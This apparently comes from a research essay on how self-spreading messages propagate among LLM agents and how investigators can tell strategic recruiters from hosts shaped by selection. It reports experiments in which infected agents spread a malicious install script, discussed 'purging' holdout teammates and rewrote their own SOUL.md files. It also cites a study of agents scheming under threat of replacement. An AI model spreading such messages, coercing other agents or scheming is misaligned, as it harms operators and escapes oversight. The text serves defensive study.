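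In the first two rows, later hosts with the message in SOUL.md made fewer approaches than the first agent, but a larger share of those approaches succeeded (71% against 62%). The researchers had assigned the partners, so no host had sought out an easier one, and some hosts simply never brought the message up. A recruiter learning to pick its targets could produce the same pattern. In a deployment, an investigator can distinguish forgetting from choosing by checking which contacts an agent skipped. A forgetful agent should skip useful and useless contacts about equally often.

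The investigator therefore needs to learn from the logs how many contacts of each kind the agent could have reached, how many it approached and how many adopted the message. The first number is easy to overlook. In one version of the coding experiment, the original agent could write to only one teammate, so approaching that teammate was not evidence of a preference. A real agent's permissions may restrict it in the same way, and it may not know about some contacts it could technically reach.

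### Messages that suit particular hosts

*Persona Parasitology* borrows a distinction from biology between generalist parasites, which exploit many kinds of host, as the cuckoo does, and specialists, which depend on a few. It predicts that Spiral Personas will split into strains, some suited to people curious about mysticism and others to different groups. A specialised strain could become concentrated in one group even if its hosts posted it everywhere.

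Papadopoulos and colleagues produced something similar in a local imitation of a social network for agents. Ordinary posts failed to spread beyond the first agent they infected. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Flash to develop a combination of a post and a malicious install script. It passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on that model, but only about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. An investigator who found it mostly in Gemini agents might think that someone had targeted them. In a sense the researchers had, by developing it on Gemini, but the infected agents that posted it had not chosen to target Gemini agents.

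Selection can also make a message better suited to its hosts without a designer. In chains of 20 hops, agents sometimes altered a message before saving it. The researchers tested surviving versions of two of the four messages on new agents, and some versions infected those agents more often than the original did. Over a longer period, different versions might come to suit different models.

Counting the approaches hosts make solves this problem if they offer the message to everyone, but not if the message specifies whom to approach. For example, one version of the whale message might include a request to show it to archive agents, and spread well because archive agents write to many others. Its hosts would seek out archive agents, which also happen to hold the recordings, without having worked out who could help.

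To distinguish an agent that is recruiting strategically from a host that is only following the message, the experimenters can add a useful contact that the message does not mention, such as a backup service with its own copy of the recordings. An agent that wants the recordings should consider the backup service once it has read the description, while a host that is only following the message should keep writing to archive agents. The experimenters can also remove the recordings from the archive agents and tell the agent they have done so. A recruiter should then lose interest in the archive agents, while a host following the message would still contact them.

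### When agents single out holdouts

Some agents in the coding team did single out particular teammates. In runs with misaligned ideologies, Gemini 3 Flash agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined. Sometimes the original agent began the discussion, and sometimes it was teammates that had started the run uninfected. In one run, an agent described the network as 83% pure, meaning that five of the six agents had joined. It proposed cutting off the sixth, whose silence it treated as non-compliance. In another run, an agent called every code contribution from one teammate an attack and wanted to lock down the codebase.

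The agents kept track of who had joined and concentrated on the rest. This resembles strategy, and they had some reason to do it, since a teammate still doing the original job could undo their changes to the shared code. But an agent would also end up concentrating on the holdouts if it simply wrote to everyone and then wrote again to those who had not agreed. When five of six agents have joined, only one target is left, however little it could contribute.

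The original agent's instructions encouraged such a rule. The instructions for the misaligned ideologies generally told it to contact every agent it could reach, and supplied answers for teammates that wanted to finish their work first. Some also included threats against agents that refused. Teammates did not see these instructions, but they read the messages the original agent wrote under them, and may have picked up its hostility to holdouts along with the ideology. Uninfected teammates later began such discussions themselves, but this is therefore only modest evidence that they had worked out a plan.

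The experiment could not separate these explanations because the teammates had the same role and tools. A follow-up could include two holdouts, one able to reverse the group's changes to the code and the other able only to read it. Both would refuse the first approach in the same words, and the infected agents would have few messages left. An agent applying a rule about holdouts should press both equally, while a recruiter should concentrate on the one that can reverse the changes, or give up on both if it thinks neither will ever agree.

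## Test whether the agent stops when spreading hurts its goal

An agent can approach useful targets without expecting anything from them, for instance because a message told it to contact archive agents. To find out what it expects, researchers can change how recruits would affect its goal and see whether it keeps recruiting. Psychologists developed this method with rats.

### Rats, levers and sugar pellets

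A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing brings it, or it may press out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then taught one group to dislike the pellets by letting the rats eat some and injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A comparison group got the same pellets and injections at separate times, so its rats had no reason to connect the two. The researchers then gave all the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

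Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the lever must deliver no pellets during the test. If pellets still arrived, even a rat pressing out of habit could taste them and learn to stop. Without them, a rat will press less only if it already knows that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants any. A rat pressing out of habit keeps going, even though it would refuse a pellet if offered one.

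Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but doesn't always. In Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After the devaluation, rats that had earned a pellet during every tone kept pressing, while those that had earned one during only half the tones pressed less. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable.

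Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, say that goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with a sense of what the result is worth. Devaluation tests change the result's worth, while contingency degradation tests break the causal link. In one contingency degradation experiment, rats earned sucrose with one action and food pellets with another. The experimenters then started giving away one of the foods, so that a rat was as likely to get it by doing nothing as by working for it. The rats responded by doing less of the action that had earned that food. Damage to the nucleus accumbens core, a brain region, makes rats less sensitive to devaluation but not to contingency degradation, so an animal can pass one test and fail the other.

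The standard measure of the causal link appears in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If an agent has a 70% chance of reaching its goal with recruits and a 20% chance without them, ΔP is 0.5. If its chance is 20% either way, ΔP is zero and recruiting is pointless, however much weight the agent gives the goal.

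### Four changes to make one at a time

Experimenters could run a similar test on AI agents, again using the agent with the whale catalogue. They would let it read about its contacts, then save its files and full context before it writes to any contact. Every run would start from a copy of this saved state, plus one note that changes a single fact. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend comparing a model with an identical copy that did not receive the input under study, over repeated runs. The runs must be repeated because a model chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies may act differently. The contacts would not reply during the test, for the same reason that the rats' lever is empty.

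One note increases the time that each message takes away from the agent's goal. In the invented figures used earlier, asking the archive agent has an expected gain of 18 hours, against lost time and risk equal to seven hours. If each message now uses up another twelve hours that the agent could have spent on the catalogue, the total loss rises to 19 hours and nobody is worth asking. The experimenters should make messages take more time rather than cap their number, because a cap would reduce the spread of any message, whatever the sender wanted.

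In another set of runs, the agent reads that someone has already published a complete catalogue. This resembles letting a rat eat its fill before the test, another common way to devalue food.

Recruits can also hinder the agent's goal. The agent might read that the archive will lock the recordings if several agents work with them, so each recruit would delay the catalogue.

In the remaining change, the software that assembles the catalogue discards anything another agent helped with. The agent still has a reason to work on the catalogue, but no reason to ask for help.

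| Change | Expected from a strategic recruiter | Expected from a host repeating a message | Note for the control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages become expensive | Stops recruiting and spends the time on the catalogue | Keeps sending messages while it has time | Messages use up time reserved for an unrelated job |
| The goal is already achieved | Stops recruiting and cataloguing | Keeps passing the message on | Someone has finished a catalogue of birdsong |
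| Recruits would obstruct the goal | Stops recruiting and works alone | Keeps passing the message on, although this damages the catalogue | Recruits would obstruct an unrelated project |
| Recruiting no longer affects the goal | Stops recruiting and works alone | Keeps passing the message on | The software discards joint work on an unrelated project |

The control notes are needed because any news can interrupt an agent, and bad news can make it cautious. If the agent also stops when recruits would obstruct a project it doesn't care about, it probably isn't protecting the whale catalogue. The experimenters should also try a note that makes recruits more valuable, such as news that the archive agent has found a thousand more recordings. A recruiter should then ask for help more often, while an agent that drops the subject after every interruption should ask less often.

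They also have to check that the agent understood the note. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a human version of the devaluation test in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get different rewards. Participants must correctly answer six questions in a row about which tilt produces which reward before the experimenters tell them that one reward has lost value. With an agent, it would be better to question a separate copy, since being asked about recruits might make the agent reconsider them.

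A correct answer shows that the agent understood the news, but the news may still not have changed what it wants. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* shows a way to check this. Rats kept pressing the lever after the devaluation, but they went to the food tray less often than rats whose food had kept its value. The devaluation had therefore worked, and the pressing was a habit. Likewise, an agent that reads that the catalogue is finished should stop adding to it. If it keeps cataloguing, the note has not devalued the goal, and the agent's continued recruiting is not evidence of a self-spreading message.

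### How many runs the test needs

The result of each run is a yes or a no, depending on whether the agent tried to recruit anyone. Suppose it does so in 60% of the control runs, and the experimenters want to be able to detect a fall to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs per condition:

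n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.6 and 0.2, and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The numerator is about 3.57 and the denominator is 0.16, so *n* is 22.3, which rounds up to 23 runs per condition. Testing four changes, each with its own control, takes 184 runs.

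Smaller effects require many more runs. To detect a fall from 60% to 40%, the experimenters would need 97 runs per condition, and with 23 they would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A test with 23 runs per condition can therefore show that an agent responds strongly to its incentives, but failing to detect a response would not show that the agent ignores them. Testing four changes also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the experimenters divide the 5% risk equally among the four comparisons, they need about 32 runs per condition instead of 23.

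The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but a message from one run can influence the next if they share a memory file. Running 23 copies of one saved state shows only how the agent behaves from that state, so the experimenters should repeat the test from several others.

### What it means to act for a reason

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the reasoning behind these tests a formal basis. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

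Their example of an agent is a mouse that can go left or right. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides in the opposite direction. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Left becomes the better choice if someone moves the cheese there, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way. A mouse that wants the cheese will switch if it knows about the change. If it doesn't know, its failure to switch isn't evidence that it doesn't want the cheese.

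In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They model a system that pursues the goal with some degree of skill, and choose the degree that best fits the observed choices. For a single choice, the score is the average log probability this model assigns to the system's actual choices, minus that of random guessing. A mouse that knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

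The same calculation works for recruiting. Suppose an agent recruits in 60% of runs when recruits would help its goal and in 20% when they would hurt it by the same amount. With equal numbers of each kind of run, it makes the choice that serves its goal 60% of the time in the first kind and 80% in the second, or 70% overall, and its score is about 0.08. An agent that recruits in 60% of runs in both situations makes the right choice only half the time and scores zero. An investigator who sees only the runs in which recruits are useful may find the two agents equally keen to recruit.

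MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can influence its final goal only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the goal. Ordinary logs can therefore mislead, because an agent that can complete its catalogue only through recruits will look as if recruits were its goal. Telling the difference requires an experiment that breaks the link between recruits and the catalogue. Measuring goal-directedness also requires experiments, because the measure depends on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

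### Do LLM agents follow their incentives?

These tests work only if agents act on what they know. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal that they have been given:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

For example, suppose a model builds a tower of blocks 16.5 cm high. Random choices would produce a tower of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 17.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.6. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

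The researchers gave each model three to five simulated blocks. One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. In other tasks, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and occasionally inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. To estimate the model's score at full ability, they tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated its score on the whole task if it did each part equally well. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task.

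Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead after measuring each block once. A recruiter might likewise read that recruits have become useless and keep recruiting. The researchers tested these models in spring 2025, and current models are far more capable, but an investigator can run a similar check on the model in question before interpreting its failure to stop.

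Everitt and colleagues also changed how much the task seemed to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter. So its effort depended partly on the stated value of the result, as a devaluation test requires. But telling a model that its answer doesn't matter is close to telling it to do less. A note that the catalogue is finished gives the agent a reason to stop without suggesting that it should.

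More recently, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, varied the incentives for agents to scheme, meaning to pursue a misaligned goal covertly. They built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and an opportunity to scheme. They could add or remove a long-term goal such as self-preservation, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about what to do, and monitoring. Across five agents, an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most, although some scheming occurred without one.

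This is what we would expect if agents scheme because it serves a goal. But the added goal may have suggested scheming to them. The researchers had also kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed when it had a goal and a light hint, which may have exaggerated the goal's effect. A devaluation test would leave the goal in the agent's instructions but make scheming useless for achieving it. If the agent then schemed less, suggestion would be a less likely explanation.

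### When a recruiter carries on

An agent that keeps recruiting after its goal has lost its value may want converts for their own sake. Kenton and colleagues describe a test for this kind of motive, in which experimenters cut the link between something the agent pursues and its consequences, then check whether the agent still adapts when the way to get it changes. For example, a mouse that crosses ice to find cheese may adjust to how slippery the ice is. If its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting.

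For the whale agent, the experimenters would first set the software to discard all joint work. They would then make it easier to win converts in one place than another, for instance by telling the agent that members of one message board readily join new projects and members of a second almost never do. An agent that wants converts should move to the first board. An agent that wants help with the catalogue has no reason to post on either, and a host that only repeats a message should post wherever it would have posted anyway.

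An agent may also recruit out of a habit from training. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The training process adapts to what actions achieve, but the finished system generally doesn't. LLM agents are more flexible because they can read about a change and respond to it. Still, an agent that always earned rewards in training by asking others for help might keep asking when help is useless. It would fail the devaluation test without carrying any self-spreading message. To check for this, experimenters can give the same model the catalogue goal without the message. If it still recruits under all four changes, the message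 isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

Bouton found that habits in rats depend heavily on where the rats learned them, and that a change of surroundings can make the behaviour goal-directed again. If agents are similar, a recruiting habit could disappear in an unfamiliar test environment and return in deployment. Running the test in a copy of the system where the recruiting occurred would be safer.

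How the agent learns about the change may also matter. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the researchers had paired the sugar water with illness, the rats did less of the second action but as much of the first as before. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. Recruiting is like the first action in that it is several steps away from the goal, a finished catalogue. An agent, unlike a rat, can learn about the damage from a note, but if it ignores the note, the experimenters should let it find catalogue entries that a recruit has ruined.

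### When an agent stops without a plan

Stopping is weaker evidence, because agents stop doing things for many reasons. A busy host may forget its message, as many did in the virus chains. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a note about obstruction could trigger a refusal. An agent might also stop because it suspects it is being tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that systems with misaligned goals may comply because compliance is useful to them. The control notes deal with most distraction and refusal, since these should occur whether the trouble affects whales or birdsong.

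Unlike a rat, a language model has read a great deal about how people behave. Schulz and Scheuber suggest that it may therefore produce the expected response by continuing a familiar kind of text. None of the 43 studies they audited, which applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, had ruled this out. An agent might similarly drop a plan that has backfired because characters in stories usually do. It would still be responding to how recruits affect its goal, so an operator could influence it by changing the incentives. But the response might fail in a situation unlike any story. This is another reason to let the agent discover the damage in its files, without any sentence saying that its plan has backfired.

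Selection can also favor messages that limit their own spread. A parasite that kills its host quickly has little time to infect others, so a milder strain may spread further. Suppose one version of the whale message makes each host write to five agents in a day, and disrupts work so much that the operator resets the host that evening. Another version includes a rule to stop whenever recruits get in the way of the work. Its hosts write to only two agents a day, but they last four days and reach eight. If 24% of the agents they contact become active hosts, as in the earlier example, R is 1.2 for the first version and about 1.9 for the second. The second version becomes more common, even if nobody intended this.

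A host carrying a message with such a rule will stop when it reads that recruits would obstruct the catalogue, so it will look like a strategic recruiter protecting its goal, although it may have no interest in whales. The other changes can reveal the difference. Operators don't reset agents because a catalogue is finished, so selection has had no chance to favour a rule for stopping then, and the host should keep writing to others. To imitate a recruiter across all four changes, the message would need a separate rule for each.

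The experimenters can also separate disruption from damage to the goal. In one set of runs, recruits interrupt the operator but speed up work on the catalogue. In another, they disturb nobody but fill the catalogue with duplicates that make it useless. A host following the rule should stop only in the first set, while a recruiter should stop only in the second, unless the interruptions in the first make the risk of exposure too great.

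If the rule is a sentence in the message, the experimenters can delete it and run the test again. A host that relied on the sentence will no longer stop, but an agent that worked out the consequences for itself still should. A recruiter might add such a sentence to avoid attracting attention, so finding one doesn't rule out recruitment. Older copies of the message may show where the rule came from. If versions without it circulated first and died out as operators reset their hosts, selection probably made the rule common. If the first message already contained it, someone may well have put it there on purpose.

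## Measure how the message changes as it is passed on

An investigator who has a copy of the message from every hop can see which parts survived and whether those parts helped it spread. A strategic recruiter is likely to vary its wording but keep asking for the same help. If the message is shaped by selection instead, the parts that make agents pass it on are likely to survive, but the payload may be lost.

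Researchers first made such comparisons with messages that people copied.

### The family tree of a chain letter

In *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) studied 33 versions of one chain letter, collected between 1980 and 1995. The letter promised benefits to readers who passed it on and threatened those who didn't with death. Nearly all the versions were faded photocopies of typed pages. The researchers think people photocopied the letter until it was hard to read, and then somebody retyped it and made new mistakes. The 33 letters had 15 different titles and gave 25 different names for the original author.

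To work out which letters were most closely related, the researchers needed a measure that could cope with rearranged sentences and with letters of different lengths. They used file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repetition, so two letters that share text take up less space compressed together than separately:

relatedness = (size of A + size of B − size of A and B together) / size of A and B together

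All sizes are compressed. If each letter shrinks to 1,000 bytes and the two together shrink to 1,250, their relatedness is 750/1,250, or 0.6. Unrelated letters score 0 and identical ones score 1.

In the resulting tree, letters with the same alteration nearly always sat together. The parts essential to keeping the letter in circulation did not change at all. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain varied more, and unfamiliar names varied most, because nothing alerts a typist who gets one wrong. In older letters, a General Welch lost his life, but in later ones Gene Welch lost his wife, and "before his death" had become "before her death" to match. Somebody had evidently changed the pronoun so that the story made sense, which takes intelligence but no plan to spread the letter.

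One letter combined details from two branches of the tree, probably because its typist had two versions. The same could easily happen among agents that read several versions in a shared folder, so an investigator shouldn't assume that every message has a single parent.

The collection contains only letters that reached the researchers, so versions without the request to pass the letter on may have appeared and died out. Such selection would explain why the request never changed, but typists may instead have taken more care over the part that obviously mattered. Some changes may have been deliberate, like many of the successful ones that VanArsdale traced.

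### Requests to copy on Facebook

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, had a far more complete record of 4,087 memes in Facebook status updates from April 2009 to October 2011, with over 460 million copies in all. Facebook had no share button for these posts yet, so people copied and pasted the text and sometimes edited it. Before April 2009, a 160-character limit had left little room for both a payload and a request to copy it.

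The researchers linked each post to the most similar earlier post by one of the user's friends. They counted a post as a mutation if it differed from everything those friends had posted. For a meme about Americans who could not afford health care, 11% of copies were mutations. Copies generally differed more from the original the further they were from the start of their chain.

Most changes didn't seem to affect how well a meme spread. The distribution of copies across versions was close to that of a Yule process, a model in which every copy is equally likely to be copied again, whatever it says, and a fixed proportion of new copies contain a change. This model also produces a few very popular versions and many rare ones. The most popular version of the health care meme had over 470,000 copies, but that doesn't alone show that its wording was better than that of other versions. It had appeared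 early, and each copy gave it another chance to be copied.

Some requests to copy do seem to have helped memes spread. Versions containing "paste if you agree" had on average 2.84 times as many copies as other versions of the same meme. In 144 memes, at least one version included a prediction that most readers wouldn't copy it but that a few with some good quality would. Versions with this kind of wording averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for all versions. In 102 of the 144 cases, the person who introduced the wording had already used it in another meme or had a friend who had, so the same appeal to copy was moving between memes with unrelated content.

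Nearly all the memes in the study included a request to copy them, because the researchers had searched for words such as "repost". They therefore compared different ways of asking, and their results don't show how much asking helps. People who added a popular phrase may also have had more friends or posted earlier.

Phrases in the middle of a meme also survived copying more often than those at either end. A four-word phrase from the middle of a meme's most popular version appeared in 70% of other versions, compared with 59% for the opening phrase and 50% for the closing one. People may have missed the ends when selecting the text, or typed something extra before or after it. A request at the end of a message may therefore disappear more often than the payload because of its position rather than its content.

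### Scoring a message among agents

An investigator could adapt these methods to agents, again using the message about the whale catalogue. At each hop, they would save the message the host sent, the text the target stored, and the message the target later sent to others. If the request to share is in the stored text but not in the next message, the target kept the request but didn't pass it on. If the request is missing from the stored text, the target dropped it when taking notes.

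Two people who don't know which hop a text came from would then mark each sentence as payload, text that urges the reader to spread the message, both, or neither. For example, a sentence that asks the reader to open the recordings and find others who can do the same is both.

Each part needs one score for its wording and another for its meaning. To score wording, Papadopoulos and colleagues took every sequence of six words in a later version and calculated what proportion also appeared in the original. A version that lost most of the original but added nothing would score 100%, so the investigator should also calculate what proportion of the original's sequences survive. If the original has 100 sequences and the later version contains 30 of them and no others, the first score is 100% and the second is 30%.

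Meaning is harder to score. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) passed texts along chains of LLM agents and measured fidelity with a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. This works for a general comparison, but a message asking agents to open the whale recordings might score as very similar to one asking them to delete the recordings. It is safer to ask a separate copy of each host what it now intends to do, or to watch what it does.

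Finally, the investigator would compare how well the altered versions spread. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What the host's version still contains | Hosts | Agents they met | New hosts | New hosts per 100 agents met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to share and whale project | 25 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Request to share only | 25 | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Whale project only | 25 | 100 | 7 | 7 |

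Losing the whale project barely reduces the spread, while losing the request cuts it by about three quarters. If these differences are real, selection will preserve the request but barely protect the project. The hosts in the second row still recruit readily but no longer mention the whale project, so a strategic recruiter should correct or abandon them.

The hosts in the third row may have dropped the request because they had little interest in the message to begin with. To rule this out, experimenters can give the three versions to new agents chosen at random and repeat the comparison.

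They also have to avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Each message in a chain comes from the one before, so an early change affects every later score. *The PIMMUR Principles* handles this with a statistical model that gives each chain its own baseline, then tests whether fidelity falls faster under one condition than another. Its experiment used 100 chains of 15 agents per condition. Ten chains of ten hops would provide far less evidence than 100 separate chains, although both involve at least 100 messages.

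### Selection, editing and luck

Requests to share can become more common in two ways. Messages with a request may win more new hosts, or agents may add requests when they rewrite messages. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) / w̄ + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ) / w̄

Here zᵢ is 1 if host *i*'s version contains a request and 0 if it doesn't, and z̄ is the share of hosts whose version contains one. Host *i* produces wᵢ new hosts, and w̄ is the average of wᵢ over all hosts. Δzᵢ is the average difference between those new hosts' versions and host *i*'s own. The covariance measures whether hosts with a request produce more new hosts, and E is an average over all hosts. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to editing.

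Suppose half the hosts have a version of the message that contains a request. Each of them produces two new hosts, the others produce one each, and one in ten copies loses the request. Selection alone would raise the share with the request from 50% to 67%, but editing lowers it to 60%. Now suppose that all hosts produce the same number of new hosts, but agents add a request to one in five of the copies that lack it. The share again rises from 50% to 60%, but without any selection. Someone who only counted requests in each round couldn't distinguish the two cases.

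Editing can greatly change a message. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relay texts through chains of 100 agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. Every agent passed something on, so no version could crowd out another. On average, only 8.8 of the 26 facts in a news article remained at the end, and most were lost in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always remained, while hedges and quotations soon disappeared. In a balanced text about data privacy, instructional wording such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13% to 3.08% of the text, although the agents hardly came to favour either side.

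So a message can lose most of its payload and become more directive without a recruiter or selection for spread. But those instructions were about handling data, and the experiment didn't measure requests to pass the text on.

LLMs also tend to push different texts towards a similar result. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps and used the score of each starting text, for instance for toxicity, to predict the score at the end:

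final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

*I* and *s* are constants estimated from the chains. When *s* is close to zero, every chain ends at much the same value, whatever the starting text. This convergence was stronger when agents had more freedom, for example in continuing a text, than when they had to rephrase it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for length. The models are now old, but an investigator can repeat the experiment with the model and message in question. If requests to share multiply even when every agent has to relay the message, the way the model rewrites text is enough to explain the increase.

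A recruiter also edits its messages, so its changes fall under the second term too. But a recruiter's requests to share should depend on how much help it still needs, while requests that come from the model's habits should appear whether or not help is needed.

Luck is the remaining possibility. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses what happens when random samples of a text repeatedly replace it. His models are much simpler than LLMs, but this part of the argument depends only on sampling. If a version makes up a share *p* of the copies and *M* new copies are drawn at random, the chance that none of them is that version is

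(1 − p)ᴹ

A version with 5% of the copies therefore has a 36% chance of vanishing when 20 new copies replace the old ones, even if it spreads as well as any other. A version with half the copies will typically gain or lose about 11 percentage points in one round. Over ten rounds, these changes can add up until one version has replaced all the others. If requests to share become common in one chain, that is weak evidence of selection, but the same change in most of a dozen separate chains would be hard to explain by chance.

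### When the ideology fades

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied virus chains carrying ideological messages, and tracked over ten hops whether the virus spread and, separately, whether the ideology survived. An agent counted as a host if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the ideology was gone. The researchers tested for the ideology by asking hosts questions designed to bring it out. To test for AI welfare, for example, they posed as a user who wanted tips for shutting down a fleet of outdated agents. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2.

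The researchers first tried the messages they had developed for the coding team. Two of the six failed to spread to the first new agent, and the one about whales rarely got beyond a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but their ideology scores were low and tended to fall. The researchers then developed new messages in the chain itself. Some of these kept their ideology mostly intact for ten hops. In others the ideology faded, but the proportion of successful encounters stayed as high as before.

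A message about AI welfare originally asked agents to write down a position on AI rights. Later versions no longer mentioned rights, but still asked each agent to treat the next as a real mind and get it to do the same. A message about American dominance originally told agents that they owed their existence to American technology. By a late hop, it told them that they depended on Linux and the type of processor they were running on, which would have been of little use to a recruiter working for American dominance.

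The researchers give two reasons for the drift. Agents often kept the default text in SOUL.md, and the ideology blended with it. They also reworded the message when passing it on, which tended to make it more acceptable to them. Both are forms of editing, and the fading alone is what we would expect from Ghafouri and Ferrara's findings. But the messages also spread at a steady rate, so they didn't need their ideology to reach new hosts, and selection did not protect it.

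Some of the successful messages avoided the drift by telling agents to copy all or part of the text word for word. The researchers compare these to quines, computer programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its whole SOUL.md with such a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to do so, and the text was passed on in additional files instead.

A small improvement in copying makes a large difference over many hops. If a payload has an 80% chance of surviving each hop, it has an 11% chance of surviving ten. At 98% per hop, the chance is 82%. Exact copying also keeps the payload attached to the request to share, so anything that helps the request spread also spreads the payload.

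A stable payload normally suggests a recruiter, but it is weak evidence if the message tells agents to copy it exactly. Experimenters could delete that instruction and run the chain again. An agent recruiting help for the whale catalogue should still explain the job correctly, though the wording may vary, while a payload that survived only through exact copying should start to change.

### Adaptation over twenty hops

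In the 20-hop chains, some altered messages came to spread better than the originals. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the four messages that included an action for agents to perform. Each also included an instruction to copy it exactly. The researchers ran 20 encounters at each hop and deleted everything except SOUL.md between hops, so they had only one text to compare.

All four messages reached the last hop. Altered versions of two of them appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The other two accumulated changes. One survived mainly as a portion of the original text, while copies of the other split into a group that had completely diverged from the original and a group that stayed closer to it and changed gradually.

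Two messages accumulated changes as they were passed on, and both produced versions that won over more new agents than the original did in tests of 50 encounters each. Some surviving versions had softer wording or a growing list of the agents that had carried them. Others had a section inviting hosts to change the text, which would create more versions for selection to act on.

These runs are the study's best evidence of selection, because nobody rewrote the messages between hops to improve them. The hosts made the changes themselves, and each version spread as far as it could win new hosts. The hosts are capable writers, though, and one may have softened a command because it expected the next agent to object. Such a change would begin as persuasion and become common through selection.

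Apparent gains in persuasiveness may also be luck. If the original message persuades 60% of agents, another version tested 50 times would have to beat it by about 19 percentage points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. When researchers test several versions, the top scorer will often look more persuasive than it is. They could check by testing the highest-scoring versions again on new agents.

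### Themes that came from the generating model

The messages in these experiments were oddly similar. Whatever their payload, many of them mentioned resonance, consciousness and surviving memory loss, or addressed agents as nodes in a network. One natural explanation is that selection favored themes that appeal to LLMs.

Papadopoulos and colleagues checked this by asking Kimi K2.5, the model that had written most of the messages, to write new ones that had not been through selection. They used the original request, then a reworded one that left out some of the language that might suggest these themes. The table shows the percentage of messages containing each theme.

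| Theme | New messages, reworded request | New messages, original request | Messages that had scored well in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Fake technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction nodes | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

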